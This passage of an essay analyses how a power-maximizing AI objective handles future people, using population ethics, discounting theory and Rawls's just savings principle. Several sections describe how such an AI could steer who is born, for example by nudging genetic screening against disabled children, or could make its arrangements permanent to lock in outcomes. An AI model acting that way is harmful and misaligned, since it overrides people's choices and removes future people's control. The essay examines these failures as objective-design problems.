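If conservation supported ten times as many people as depletion, the AI would choose depletion, even though each person under conservation could attain 512 goals instead of 64.

Listing everyone who might ever exist causes the opposite error. A person who is never born adds 1, while a person born with 6 bits adds only 1/64, so nearly every birth is a large improvement. This has the same effect as setting the neutral level, the amount of power above which an added person improves the score, at zero bits. The table shows how many people with 6 bits would score the same as 8 billion people with 9 bits.

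| How the AI counts people | Depleted population that ties | The AI chooses depletion if the depleted population is |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over whoever is alive | 1 billion | smaller |
| Average over whoever is alive | none | (never) |
| Neutral level of 0 bits | 8.1 billion | larger |
| Neutral level of 3 bits | 9 billion | larger |
| Neutral level of 5 bits | 15 billion | larger |
| Neutral level between 6 and 9 bits | none | (never) |

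At a neutral level of 3 bits, an extra billion people make up for the loss of seven eighths of everybody's goals. A neutral level between 6 and 9 bits prevents this, but the designer could choose it only because they knew what levels of power the two policies would lead to.

In 2017 Parfit suggested that one outcome is in one way better than another if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. If we count existing with some power as a benefit, this principle settles the case in which the published formula gives a tie, because an outcome with eight times as many people, each with more power, is better in both ways. It doesn't settle a choice between 15 billion people with 6 bits each and 8 billion with 9, because the larger group has more power in total (90 billion bits against 72 billion) but less per person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of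 Philosophy objects to mixed theories of this kind that nobody has said how to weigh their parts against each other, which an AI would need to know.

### Whether too little control can wrong someone

Kavka's best-known case concerns power more than welfare. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave, in return for \$50,000. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child. Most people still find the contract outrageous, and the reason seems to be more that someone else owns the child than how the child feels.

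On one account the couple violate the child's right not to be a slave, and it doesn't matter that the child is no worse off for existing. James Woodward supports this with the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell somebody a seat because of that person's race. The refusal wrongs the traveller even if the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. (This account needs a theory on which rights protect interests. Some philosophers hold that one can have a right against somebody only if one is able to enforce or waive it, and people born in 200 years can do neither towards us.)

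Parfit replies that people who are glad to be alive may waive such a right. He mentions a man, born when his mother was 14, who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's early years had been hard, but he did not think his mother had wronged him. David Velleman answers that being glad to be alive doesn't waive the right to be born into good enough circumstances. Parfit accepts that rights may provide some objection to depletion, because not everyone would waive them.

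Future people's waiver of a right counts for less when the right concerns control. Someone who waives a right can normally insist on it instead, but people under a permanent constitution cannot. Their approval may also result from the arrangement itself. MacAskill imagines citizens designed to approve of a dictatorship, and such citizens would waive any right.

A second objection is that the appeal to rights condemns too much. If being born a slave violates a child's rights, then an enslaved couple who cannot escape would do wrong by having a child, which seems harsh. The philosopher Hallie Liberto suggests that the couple with the contract act wrongly because they exploit their child, gaining from the child's lack of freedom, whereas the enslaved couple do not. This account covers lock-in that benefits living people, such as a constitution made permanent because they want certainty, but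 not an AI that closes off later people's options when nobody gains, as an AI might if the list of people it counts is badly chosen.

Other philosophers deny that a harm must leave someone worse off. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a gold bar falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. This harms you even though you are richer overall. Eduardo Rivera-López and Lukas Meyer hold that creating someone whose life falls below a certain threshold harms that person, even if the life is worth living. *Intergenerational Justice* similarly describes the risk to future people as having their options "reduced to an inadequate range".

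Depletion leaves later people with 6 bits, so it harms all of them if the threshold is 7 bits and none of them if it is 5. Parfit considers a comparative standard, a right to the same range of opportunities as other generations. If people today have 8 bits, later people with 6 can appeal to this right. If people today have 4 bits, later people are better off than people today even after depletion, and Parfit thinks no plausible theory of rights would entitle later people to still more. The impersonal comparison favours conservation in both cases.

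Using a threshold in bits would also mean condemning some choices that wrong no one. A child with a severe illness may have very little power and a good life, and the parents do not wrong the child by having it. The slave child has a much stronger complaint at the same level of power, because other people are withholding control they could hand over. Once the slave child exists, the child's life no longer depends on the contract, and the owner could make that same child better off at any time by granting freedom. So no one can justify keeping a living person powerless on the grounds that the person would otherwise not exist.

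This suggests a better test than a number of bits. People have a complaint about their low control, however they came to exist, if someone could now give them more and refuses. In most reversible arrangements, someone could. A machine that enforces a constitution takes power from living people every day it runs, and a rule protecting whoever is alive at the time would forbid it to continue. The test does not cover irreversible choices. After depletion or a lock-in that cannot be undone, no one can give the people affected more control, and those who made the choice did so before any of them existed. An AI under such a rule would have a reason to make its arrangements permanent early, before the rule covered the people who would have to live with them.

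A designer who wants to close that gap might require that the AI's decisions be justifiable to the people who will live with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of this kind, developed by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns in 2016 and 2024, on which we owe a justification to everyone who will in fact exist but not to merely possible people. "Otherwise you would not exist" does look like a poor justification for a law that people can never change. But on this view, the choice we have to justify also determines whom we owe a justification. Before the choice, the people who would live under conservation and those who would live under depletion are all merely possible, so a defender of the view has to explain why one group's reasons should guide us.

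### Duties to a generation and duties that pass through it

One can also ask what we owe to a generation as a whole rather than to individuals, or to a country that will still exist when all its members have changed. Partridge argues that moral duties are in any case owed to people under a description. I shouldn't leave broken glass on a beach because somebody may walk there barefoot, even though no particular person ever benefits if I take care. In the same sense, we can have a duty to whoever lives in 2200.

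This gives the right answer about depletion, and it is close to what anonymity already does. It becomes a separate proposal if the AI measures what the group can attain together, an option that Heitzig and Potham mention. A country that exists under both policies can lose collective power, so we can again identify who loses. But a dictatorship might score well on this measure, because a country may be able to attain a great deal together while most of its citizens can do very little alone.

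Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, argues that duties to children who are already alive can also protect distant people. The two main premises are that justice requires equal resources for people who live at the same time, other things being equal, and that it is wrong to put others in a position where they can't meet their own obligations. Howarth illustrates the argument with a society that eats part of its corn and plants the rest. Suppose the stock is 100 units, planted corn doubles by the next generation, and each generation needs at least 10 units to have lives worth living. If adults owe equal treatment only to their living children, Howarth's equations allow the first two generations 63.3 units each, with 10 for every generation after them. But the second generation could not eat 63.3 units and also treat its own children as equals, so the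 first generation has put it in a position where it can't meet its obligations. The same reasoning applies to every later generation, and the only consumption that satisfies it is 50 units for each generation, for ever.

No step in this argument involves a person whose existence depends on the choice. For an AI, the corresponding rule would be to leave today's children able to pass on as much power as they have themselves. A designer would have to add this rule as a constraint, because Heitzig and Potham's measure treats providing for one's children as one possible goal among many. The rule would forbid depletion if people today have 8 bits but not if they have 6, since everyone would then have the same 6 bits. Howarth's model also assumes a constant population, and he leaves for later work the case where people choose how many children to have.

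### Choosing people who are easy to empower

Anonymity makes people interchangeable in the objective, so an AI can raise its score either by giving future people more power or by changing who will exist.

Heitzig and Potham write that if a person's reliability in choosing, $\beta_h$, varies with the state of the world, the robot has an incentive to bring about states in which it is higher. They have in mind the same person in different situations, but the incentive applies equally to the choice between different people. With $\zeta = 2$, someone with $\beta_h = 3$ does best with a menu of about 19 options, which gives 2.4 bits, while someone with $\beta_h = 4$ does best with about 54, which gives 3.8 bits. With both menus optimal, the AI can gain the further 1.4 bits only if the second kind of person exists instead of the first.

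Inequality aversion makes this incentive worse. Suppose that a couple will have either a child who will reach 2 bits, because of a severe disability, or a different child who will reach 9. Replacing the first child with the second lowers total disempowerment by 0.248, while helping the first child to reach 3 bits lowers it by 0.125. The AI therefore gains about twice as much by preventing the disabled child's birth as by doubling the number of goals open to that child. The extra weight on those who have least is meant to direct help towards them, but it also gives an AI that can influence who is born a reason to prevent their births. The AI could do this without force, by recommending genetic screening more strongly to some couples than to others, or by making housing cheaper where it expects births of the kind it favours.

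An AI that maximized satisfaction could favour creating people with modest wants. Maximizing individual power is safer in this respect, because the measure counts every goal that people might have, regardless of which ones they do have, so contented people score no higher than ambitious ones. This protection disappears if the designer weights goals by how likely people are to have them. If only one of 64 equally likely goals is attainable, a person scores $\log_2 \tfrac{1}{64} = -6$ bits. Somebody who is certain to want only that goal scores 0, the highest possible value. The AI would then have an incentive to fill a locked-in society with people who want only what it offers.

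Partridge thinks we needn't worry about the countless possible people our daily actions keep from existing, because we can't rationally control the process and so aren't morally responsible for it. This is reasonable for everyday human actions, but it doesn't excuse an AI that can foresee how its actions affect who is born and uses those effects to raise its score.

A designer could remove the AI's incentive to change who is conceived by calculating future power for a standard population. The AI would assume that, whatever it does, people born in any later year will have the same mix of inborn abilities and needs as people born today, and it would take their number from an outside forecast. Depletion would still count as a loss, because it leaves this population with fewer options. Schools, medical treatment and wheelchair ramps would still count as gains, because they help people after conception.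 But this departs from Parfit's view of the two medical programmes, because the AI would value the treatment during pregnancy and give no value to the advice to wait two months, although both prevent the same number of disabilities. That may be acceptable, since doctors can still offer the advice and couples can decide whether to follow it.

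## Discounting future people's control

An AI can give future people's power less weight because it comes later. Economists discount future income in the same way, and Heitzig and Potham discount future power through the robot's discount factor $\gamma_r$. Discounting rules out the largest sacrifices by living people, but it does so by giving less weight to everyone later, including people whom a lock-in would leave without any choice. Some familiar reasons for discounting income also do not apply to control. The calculations below apply Heitzig and Potham's formulas, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ equal to 1 and one representative person per generation unless stated otherwise.

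### What a factor of 0.99 a year does

At 0.99 a year, power a century away has a weight of 0.37, and power five centuries away has a weight of 0.007. If a generation lasts 25 years, each one counts 0.78 times as much as the one before, and all later generations together count as

$$\frac{0.99^{25}}{1-0.99^{25}}\approx 3.5$$

The cut from 10 bits to 1 in the earlier example needs sixteen later generations to justify it. With discounting, later generations never add up to that many, so the AI refuses the cut however long humanity lasts. This holds for any discount rate above about 0.24% a year. The AI would still make smaller cuts. To give every later generation its extra bit, it would reduce the number of goals living people can achieve from 1,024 to 10, though not to 2.

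The AI also would not make some sacrifices that many people would want it to make. Suppose the same cut from 10 bits to 1 would prevent a lock-in that reduces every generation after a certain date from 10 bits to 0. The AI makes the cut only if the lock-in would begin within about 220 years. If the lock-in would begin more than about 1,530 years from now, the AI would not take away even one of living people's 1,024 goals to prevent it.

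Heitzig and Potham suggest that their robot has a reason not to disempower people even in the far future. It compares actions on a logarithmic scale, so a delay subtracts the same amount from every action's score and leaves the differences unchanged. But this holds only if the years before the effect add nothing to the total. They do add something, because people in those years have finite power, and as the delay grows, this shared amount becomes much larger than the distant difference. In the table, each step is a year, and one person is alive at a time and has 10 bits of power until a lock-in permanently reduces everyone to 0.

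| Lock-in begins | Gain in long-term power from avoiding it | Odds that the AI avoids it, at $\beta_r=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| now | 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| in 100 years | 8.6 bits | 375 to 1 |
| in 500 years | 2.9 bits | 7.7 to 1 |
| in 1,000 years | 0.06 bits | about even |

### Four reasons for a lower weight

A single discount factor can stand for four quite different reasons, and the objective already has a place for three of them.

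| Reason to give later power less weight | Whether it applies to control | Its place in the power objective |
|---|---|---|
| Later benefits matter less simply because they are later (pure time preference) | As much or as little as to consumption | $\gamma_r$ |
| Nobody may be there | Yes | The probabilities in the AI's model |
| Later people will have more | Only if they will have more control | Inequality aversion over time, $\eta$ |
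| The effects of an action are uncertain | It depends on the action | The probabilities in the AI's model |

The chance of human extinction supports only a low discount rate. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on climate change for the British government, assumed a 0.1% chance per year of extinction from causes other than climate change and used that figure as its rate of pure time preference. With $\gamma_r = 0.999$, power a century away has a weight of 0.90, and all later generations together count as 39.5 generations. The AI then does make the cut from 10 bits to 1, once 21 generations stand to gain instead of 16.

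Including the risk of extinction in $\gamma_r$ shrinks a disempowerment term, so a year in which nobody exists gets the same score as one in which everyone is all-powerful. This does no harm if the AI can't affect the risk. If it can, the designer should put the risk into the model and choose a score for an empty world.

Uncertainty about effects is a good reason to discount some actions, but a poor reason to discount all effects by date. A change to the school syllabus may have no effect after a century, but a constitution enforced by machines is meant to have the same effect in 2500 as in 2100. A uniform discount rate shrinks both by the same factor. Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that over the long horizons of climate policy, discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the considerations they are meant to represent. The objection is at least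 as strong for future people's control, since lock-in matters because its effects do not fade.

### The Ramsey rule and its counterpart for power

Economists usually combine pure time preference and growth in a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives it by asking how large a later gain in consumption has to be to make up for a small loss now, if the aim is to maximize a discounted sum of well-being. The required annual return is

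$$r = \delta + \theta g$$

where $\delta$ is the rate of pure time preference, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. (Economists usually write $\eta$ for $\theta$, but here $\eta$ already has another meaning.) With $\delta = 1\%$, $\theta = 2$ and $g = 2\%$, the rate is 5%.

The power objective has a similar term. A small gain in aggregate power $P_u$ in year $u$ lowers total disempowerment in proportion to $\gamma_r^{\,u}\,2^{-\eta P_u}$. With $\eta = 1$, each bit that people already have halves the value of the next. If power rises by $b$ bits a year, the weight of a further bit therefore falls at the annual rate

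$$r_P = -\ln\gamma_r + \eta\, b \ln 2$$

A gain of one bit per 25-year generation means $b = 0.04$, which makes the second term about 2.8% a year. Adding the 1% from $\gamma_r = 0.99$ gives a total discount rate of 3.8% a year, so a bit gained a century from now counts 0.023 times as much as a bit gained today.

The resemblance is closer if we count goals instead of bits. A person with $n$ attainable goals adds $1/n$ to total disempowerment, and $-1/n$ is the standard utility function in this literature when $\theta = 2$. In general, $\theta = 1+\xi\eta$.

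Since the objective already contains the growth term, $\gamma_r$ should reflect $\delta$, not $r$. A designer who took a 5% rate from a cost-benefit manual and set $\gamma_r = 0.95$ would count growth twice. All later generations together would then count for less than 0.4 times as much as a living generation.

The growth term becomes negative if later people will have less control. If each generation loses one bit, the term is −2.8% and the overall discount rate at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ is −1.8%, so a bit a century from now counts 5.9 times as much as a bit today. Control could fall even as incomes rise. People under a permanent constitution could be far richer than we are and still be unable to change their laws, so economic growth is not a reason to discount their control.

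Being uncertain whether people's power will rise or fall does not solve the problem either. Suppose power is equally likely to rise steadily or fall steadily, by one bit per generation. After four generations, a further bit is worth either 16 times as much as today or a sixteenth as much, which averages to about 8 times as much. Even with a discount factor of 0.99 a year, that bit still counts about three times as much as one today.

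### The dispute over climate policy

The Stern Review used a consumption discount rate of 1.4% and called for immediate, large cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus used 5% and recommended increasing effort gradually. Greaves reports that critics such as Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman traced this disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate. The table gives the inputs Greaves lists, along with two sets of official guidance for projects of less than 30 years. The last column is derived by setting $\gamma_r = 1-\delta$, again with 25-year generations.

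| | $\delta$ | $\theta$ | $g$ | Rate on consumption | All later generations together count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 39.5 |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 1.5 |
| British guidance (2003) | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| French guidance (2005) | 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% | no limit |

The French rate for consumption is higher than the British one and nearly three times Stern's. For power, the French value would be the most demanding of all, because only $\delta$ goes into $\gamma_r$. Of the five, only Stern's value and the French one would let the AI make the cut from 10 bits to 1.

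Nordhaus objected that we can observe the discount rate in markets, where the return on capital is around 6%, and that Stern had replaced people's actual choices with a planner's ethics. Greaves sets out several replies. Market rates reflect the right trade-off only if society already saves the right amount and investors bear all the effects of their investments. How people discount their own future pleasures doesn't show how to weigh other people's lives. And a government may be a trustee for the unborn as well as an agent of present voters. The appeal to markets is even weaker for control, because nobody trades the ability of people in 2300 to amend their constitution, so there is no market return from which a designer could infer the rate.

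### Whether being later is a reason in itself

Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible and comes merely from a weak imagination. The basic argument is that moral value should be impartial between dates. If curing a headache is worth the same on any date, other things being equal, then so is being able to choose one's work or one's government. Applying the same discount rate to the past also has absurd results. At 1% a year, a loss of freedom five centuries ago would count about 150 times as much as the same loss today.

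Greaves describes another argument, due to Tyler Cowen, about a person, Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. If her life would go slightly better in the next century and nobody else is affected, the later life should be the better outcome, yet a discounted sum of well-being may rank it lower. The power formula errs in the opposite direction if the list of counted people changes with the state of the world. Sarah adds disempowerment whenever she lives, and discounting shrinks that disempowerment if she lives later. For a single year of life, the formula ranks 9 bits a century from now above 10 bits today, although Sarah would have half as many goals to choose from and nobody else would gain.

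Defenders of time preference reply that morality lets us favour those close to us. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that impartiality also asks too much, calculating that under plausible conditions it would make us save over two thirds of our income. Greaves notes that Arrow's objection is especially strong because the beneficiaries would be richer than the savers. It is weaker in the example of the cut from 10 bits to 1, where later people have only 4 bits. Some economists agree that the sacrifice is excessive but blame the utility function, and would make it more averse to inequality. For power, that means raising $\eta$, which only increases the number of generations needed, as in the earlier example.

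Ramsey had spoken differently about distant times in a private talk before his 1928 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper expressed a rate for society. The power objective separates these two kinds of discounting, using $\gamma_h$ for a person's own goals and $\gamma_r$ for later moments, so evidence that people are impatient is relevant only to $\gamma_h$.

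Heitzig and Potham simply assume pure time preference in their impatience axiom, and little else in their proof depends on it. The other axioms require only that $\gamma_r$ be positive, and the impatience axiom then requires it to be below 1. If a designer replaced that axiom with one under which the order of moments makes no difference, $\gamma_r$ would equal 1. The formula for long-term power would still work, because the model contains finitely many moments, but the rule against declining power would have to be rewritten because it divides by $1-\gamma_r$, which would be zero.

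### Equal treatment of infinitely many generations

If there are infinitely many generations and all get equal weight, the sum may be infinite for every option, so it can't rank them. A series of theorems limits what any ranking rule can do, and *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) states them precisely. A stream here is an infinite list of numbers, one for each generation's level of consumption or well-being, but the numbers can equally stand for power.

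Tjalling Koopmans considered complete rankings of all bounded streams, where complete means that the ranking compares any two. He imposed five conditions:

- Small changes to a stream, measured by the largest change in any one period, never cause a jump in the ranking.
- The first generation's level makes a difference in at least one case.
- The ranking of levels in the first period, in the first two periods, or in all periods after the first does not depend on the levels elsewhere.
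- If two streams begin with the same level, deleting it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their order unchanged.
- A stream that is at least as high in every period is at least as good.

Any ranking that meets all five must order streams by

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\alpha^{t-1}u(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

where $x_t$ is the level in period $t$, and $u$ is continuous and never decreasing. None of the conditions mentions impatience, but together they imply it. Koopmans preferred neutrality between generations on ethical grounds and gave it up because of this result. Denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, he said, was "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers points out that this is reassuring only if later generations are no worse off than earlier ones.

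Diamond (1965) showed in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* that, for streams of numbers between 0 and 1, no complete ranking can satisfy the same continuity condition, count raising one generation and lowering none as an improvement, and treat generations equally, so that swapping the levels of two generations makes no difference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity but required the ranking to come from a numerical score, and showed that no such score can satisfy the other two conditions.

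Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking satisfying those two conditions exists if it doesn't have to come from a score. But his proof doesn't show how to find one, and Lauwers and William Zame later showed that nobody can define one explicitly. A programmer therefore has to give up equal treatment, completeness or sensitivity to every generation's gains.

A rule can give up completeness and still make useful comparisons. Under the overtaking rule, one stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays there. This leaves some pairs unranked, but it ranks 10 bits for ever above 11 bits for a thousand years and nothing afterwards. An AI could use the rule to reject lock-in, although it would also make the cut from 10 bits to 1.

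Alcantud, in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, finds that scores of the kind Basu and Mitra studied are also incompatible with almost any strict preference for reducing inequality between generations. Discounting does not avoid this problem, because the discount factor in the power formula works against the reduction in inequality that $\eta$ is meant to achieve. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, moving a little power from living people to people a century away improves the score only if the later people have at least 1.45 bits less. For people five centuries away, the gap must be at least 7.25 bits. If the AI could move bits freely between dates, it would let the number of goals people can attain fall by 1% a year, from 1,024 today to about 7 in five centuries.

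These theorems are a weak argument for discounting in practice. They concern infinite futures, while Heitzig and Potham's model is finite, and humanity will presumably end at some point. Greaves also reports Partha Dasgupta's answer that even if we need a positive rate for mathematical reasons, it can be arbitrarily small. A rate of $10^{-100}$% a year satisfies Koopmans's conditions as well as 1% does, but would not protect living people at all.

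### Giving the long run a weight of its own

Lowering the discount rate may also only postpone a loss. In an example from Lauwers, every generation can fell a moderate amount of a forest and have a utility of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, $n$ generations can limit themselves to a utility of 0.1 so that the next $n$ enjoy 1 each, after which the forest is gone. With normalized weights, the best plan of the second kind scores 0.3025, compared with 0.25 for the first, so discounting favors destroying the forest. These numbers imply that the forest is gone after about 160 generations with a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, and after about 1,600 with a factor of 0.999.

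Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, starts from two axioms, that neither the present nor the future may dictate society's choices. The present dictates if, whenever one stream is better than another, nothing that happens after some sufficiently late date could reverse their order. Discounting has this feature. The future dictates if changes to early periods can never reverse the order. As Lauwers states the result, a continuous ranking that avoids both and also meets Koopmans's independence condition must have the form

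$$\sum_{t}\lambda_t x_t + \varphi(x)$$

The weights $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite sum, as in discounting, and $\varphi$ depends only on how the stream behaves in the long run. No one can specify $\varphi$ explicitly for all streams, so a designer could restrict the rule to streams that converge, or replace $\varphi$ with the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning.

An AI might have to choose between giving people 10 bits of empowerment forever and giving them 11 bits for a thousand years, followed by a permanent lock-in at 0. Under a plain discounted average, the first option scores 10 and the second almost 11, so the AI accepts the lock-in. If the rule also adds more than a tenth of the long-run level to this average, the AI rejects the lock-in, however long it is delayed.

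Under the same rule, the AI would probably never impose the cut from 10 bits to 1. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the net loss in the discounted part is 0.39 if living people make the sacrifice. If the next generation makes it instead, starting from 4 bits, the loss is 0.26, and it keeps shrinking with every further delay. The long-run gain is the same whichever generation makes the sacrifice. The AI would therefore leave it to the next generation, and do so again when that generation's turn came. A lock-in is different because the AI can't restore the long-run level afterwards. This combination is attractive for an empowerment objective because it guards against permanent losses without requiring large sacrifices for permanent gains.

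The rule gives no extra weight to a lock-in that lasts a million years and then ends, because the long-run level is the same as without the lock-in. A finite model also has no long run, so the designer has to pick a stand-in, such as the average over the model's last thousand years.

A different proposal, by Geir Asheim and Mitra, discounts later generations but gives no weight to a generation that is better off than those after it. This rule rejects lock-in however distant it is, since 10 bits for a thousand years and 0 afterwards scores no better than 0 throughout. But it is also harsher on living people. On the disempowerment scale, with the same discount factor, an AI following this rule would cut living people to as few as 6 goals to give everyone later an extra bit, whereas under ordinary discounting it would leave them no fewer than 10. It would take away all their choices to prevent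 the distant lock-in.

### Rates that decline

Many economists have wanted a high discount rate for the next few decades and a low one for the far future. Weitzman defended this in 1998 by arguing that if we don't know which constant rate is right, we should average the discount factors. Over long periods, that average depends mostly on the lowest rate. If 1% and 5% a year are equally likely, the effective rate is 3% for the first year, averages 1.7% over a century and approaches 1% over longer periods. In 2001 Weitzman applied the method to the answers of 2,160 economists. Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result, a rate that rises towards the highest candidate. According to Greaves, most participants in the later debate accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why and when it holds.

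Official guidance has since recommended lower discount rates for more distant effects. In 2003 the British government recommended 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away and 1% beyond that, and in 2005 a French report recommended 2% for everything more than 30 years away. These rates apply to consumption, so a designer cannot copy them into $\gamma_r$.

Weitzman's method would weaken the protection that discounting gives living people. Suppose a designer is unsure whether $\gamma_r$ should be 0.99 or 0.999. The later generations count as 3.5 at 0.99 and 39.5 at 0.999, so the AI makes the cut from 10 bits to 1 once the designer gives 0.999 a probability of about 35%. Averaging over moral disagreement in this way is contested. Greaves notes that Arrow and others think uncertainty about values needs a different treatment from uncertainty about facts, but that they neither argue for this nor propose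 such a treatment.

A declining discount rate can also make a planner reverse its own decisions. Suppose an AI discounts at 1% a year for the next hundred years and at 0.1% after that, always counting from the present. Today it would have the people of year 150 give up one unit of value so that the people of year 175 gain 1.1, because it gives the later group 0.975 times the weight of the earlier one. In year 150 that ratio is only 0.78, so the AI rejects the trade. If it foresees this, it has a reason to make today's plan irreversible, which would itself be a form of lock-in. The designer can avoid the problem by tying the lower rate to a calendar date, so that the ratio between any two years' weights never changes.

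## Just savings: what each generation owes the next

Discounting protects living people by giving later generations less weight. The American philosopher John Rawls rejected it. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, he thought that such devices "simply mitigate the consequences of mistaken principles". He instead limited the demands on the present through his just savings principle. Under this principle, each generation must help build and maintain just institutions, but once they are secure, it doesn't have to make its successors any richer. Rawls wrote about income and wealth, so the examples in bits below are derived from Heitzig and Potham's formulas, with one representative person per generation and no discounting.

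### Why favouring the worst-off forbids saving

Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the people who have least. Among people alive at the same time, those who have more can meet this condition, for example by paying taxes. Across generations, however, benefits pass only from earlier generations to later ones. Rawls pointed out that the first generations gain hardly anything from saving, while the last gain the most and give the least.

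Economists usually turn the difference principle into maximin, the rule of choosing the option that leaves the worst-off in the best position. Suppose three successive generations have 4, 5 and 6 bits of individual power. If the first gives up half a bit and each of the others gains 2 bits, they end up with 3.5, 7 and 8. Maximin rules out this exchange because the minimum falls from 4 to 3.5, and would do so even if the later generations gained 20 bits each. Under Heitzig and Potham's sum, the exchange is better than no exchange at $\eta = 1$, because total disempowerment falls from 0.109 to 0.100, but worse at $\eta = 2$.

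Maximin therefore implies that there should be no net saving if the population and technology stay the same. If the population grows, the first generation must save enough to equip the additional people. If technology improves by itself, later generations will be better off anyway, so maximin implies that the first generation should run down its capital. Rawls knew that his principle had these implications and declined to apply it between generations.

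### Saving until institutions are secure

Rawls proposed a savings schedule, which sets the fraction of its output a society should save at each level of wealth. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, divides it into two stages. During accumulation, each generation adds to the capital stock, which includes education and health as well as machines. The fraction saved starts small and rises as the society grows richer, because saving becomes less of a hardship. Once just institutions are firmly in place, the society enters a steady state and the net saving required falls to zero, though it must still maintain the institutions and the wealth they depend on. Rawls rejected the idea that a society must reach a high standard of living before it can be just.

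Rawls also ranks the savings schedule below basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity but above the difference principle. A society therefore can't improve the position of its poorest members by using up what later people need for just institutions. Nor can it save by taking away basic liberties, such as the freedom to choose one's work. An AI that followed this order could not restrict living people's basic liberties to build up power for later generations, however many generations stood to gain.

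### Care for one's children

Rawls derives his principles from a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They don't know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. *Justice and Future Generations* notes that Rawls considered an assembly of everyone who will ever live and dismissed the idea as stretching fantasy too far. But if the people choosing all belong to one generation and care only about themselves, they have no reason to save, because nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved.

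In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls solved this by assuming that they represent family lines and care about their descendants. The economists Kenneth Arrow (1973) and Partha Dasgupta (1974) tested the assumption in a formal model, which Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, restate. Each generation inherits a stock $k_t$, consumes $c_t$ of it and invests the rest, which grows by a factor $\gamma > 1$:

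$$k_{t+1} = \gamma\,(k_t - c_t)$$

If people care only about their own consumption, maximin keeps the stock and consumption constant for ever. Robert Solow reached the same result in 1974. In Howarth's corn example, where the stock is 100 units and planted corn doubles, every generation eats 50 units and plants 50.

Now suppose that each generation's welfare is $U(c_t) + \beta\,U(c_{t+1})$, where $\beta$ measures how much it cares about its children's consumption. Arrow assumed that $\gamma\beta > 1$, so that at equal levels of consumption, parents gain more by passing a unit on than by consuming it. Under maximin, consumption then follows a saw-tooth pattern. With a logarithmic $U$ and $\beta = 7/8$ (illustrative values chosen here), successive generations consume 40, 70, 40 and 70 units. The first generation accepts 40 because its children's 70 makes up for it. The children are already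 better off than their parents, so maximin gives no reason to raise their welfare further by making their own children prosperous, and the cycle starts again. Arrow doubted that this pattern matches anyone's idea of justice. But Suga and Udagawa prove that it also follows from a set of general conditions, including one on fairness between groups of successive generations.

The plan can also be inconsistent over time. In the example, the second generation inherits 120 units and is supposed to eat 70. If it applies maximin from its own position instead, it eats only 48 and plants the rest for its children. The first generation ate only 40 so that its children could have 70. Its welfare is now 10.2, using base-2 logarithms, whereas it would have been 10.6 if everyone had eaten 50. An AI could make the original plan work only by preventing the second generation from saving more for its own children,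 which would be a small lock-in.

Later economists found that this inconsistency is possible but not inevitable. Guillermo Calvo (1978) argued that parents who care about their children should also consider the children's care for the grandchildren. He proved that maximin then gives a consistent plan in a standard growth model, according to the HET Website. *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency* (Leininger 1985) showed that in a wider class of models, the best plan may or may not be consistent. *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology* (Asheim 1988) found that with a nonrenewable resource, consistency depends on the starting conditions.

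### What each generation would want from its predecessors

The philosopher Jane English made the more basic objection that Rawls, by assuming that people care about their descendants, put the duty to save into his premises instead of deriving it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls dropped the assumption. The people in the original position again care only about themselves, but they must choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Anyone who wants to inherit something must therefore accept the same duty towards those who come next. Rawls treats any failure by earlier generations to save as a separate problem about how to respond to people who break the rules. Pontin, in *The Role of ‘Previous Generations’ in the Just Savings Principle*, regards Rawls's revision as an improvement because past generations are more tangible than future ones.

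The new justification suits an empowerment objective better than the old one because it doesn't rely on parents' care for their children. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives that care no special weight.

But it has a gap, because the people in the original position might turn out to be the first generation, which has to save without having inherited anything. Picchio tries to close the gap with an example whose numbers stand for levels of income and wealth.

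| Savings principle | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving that never stops | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

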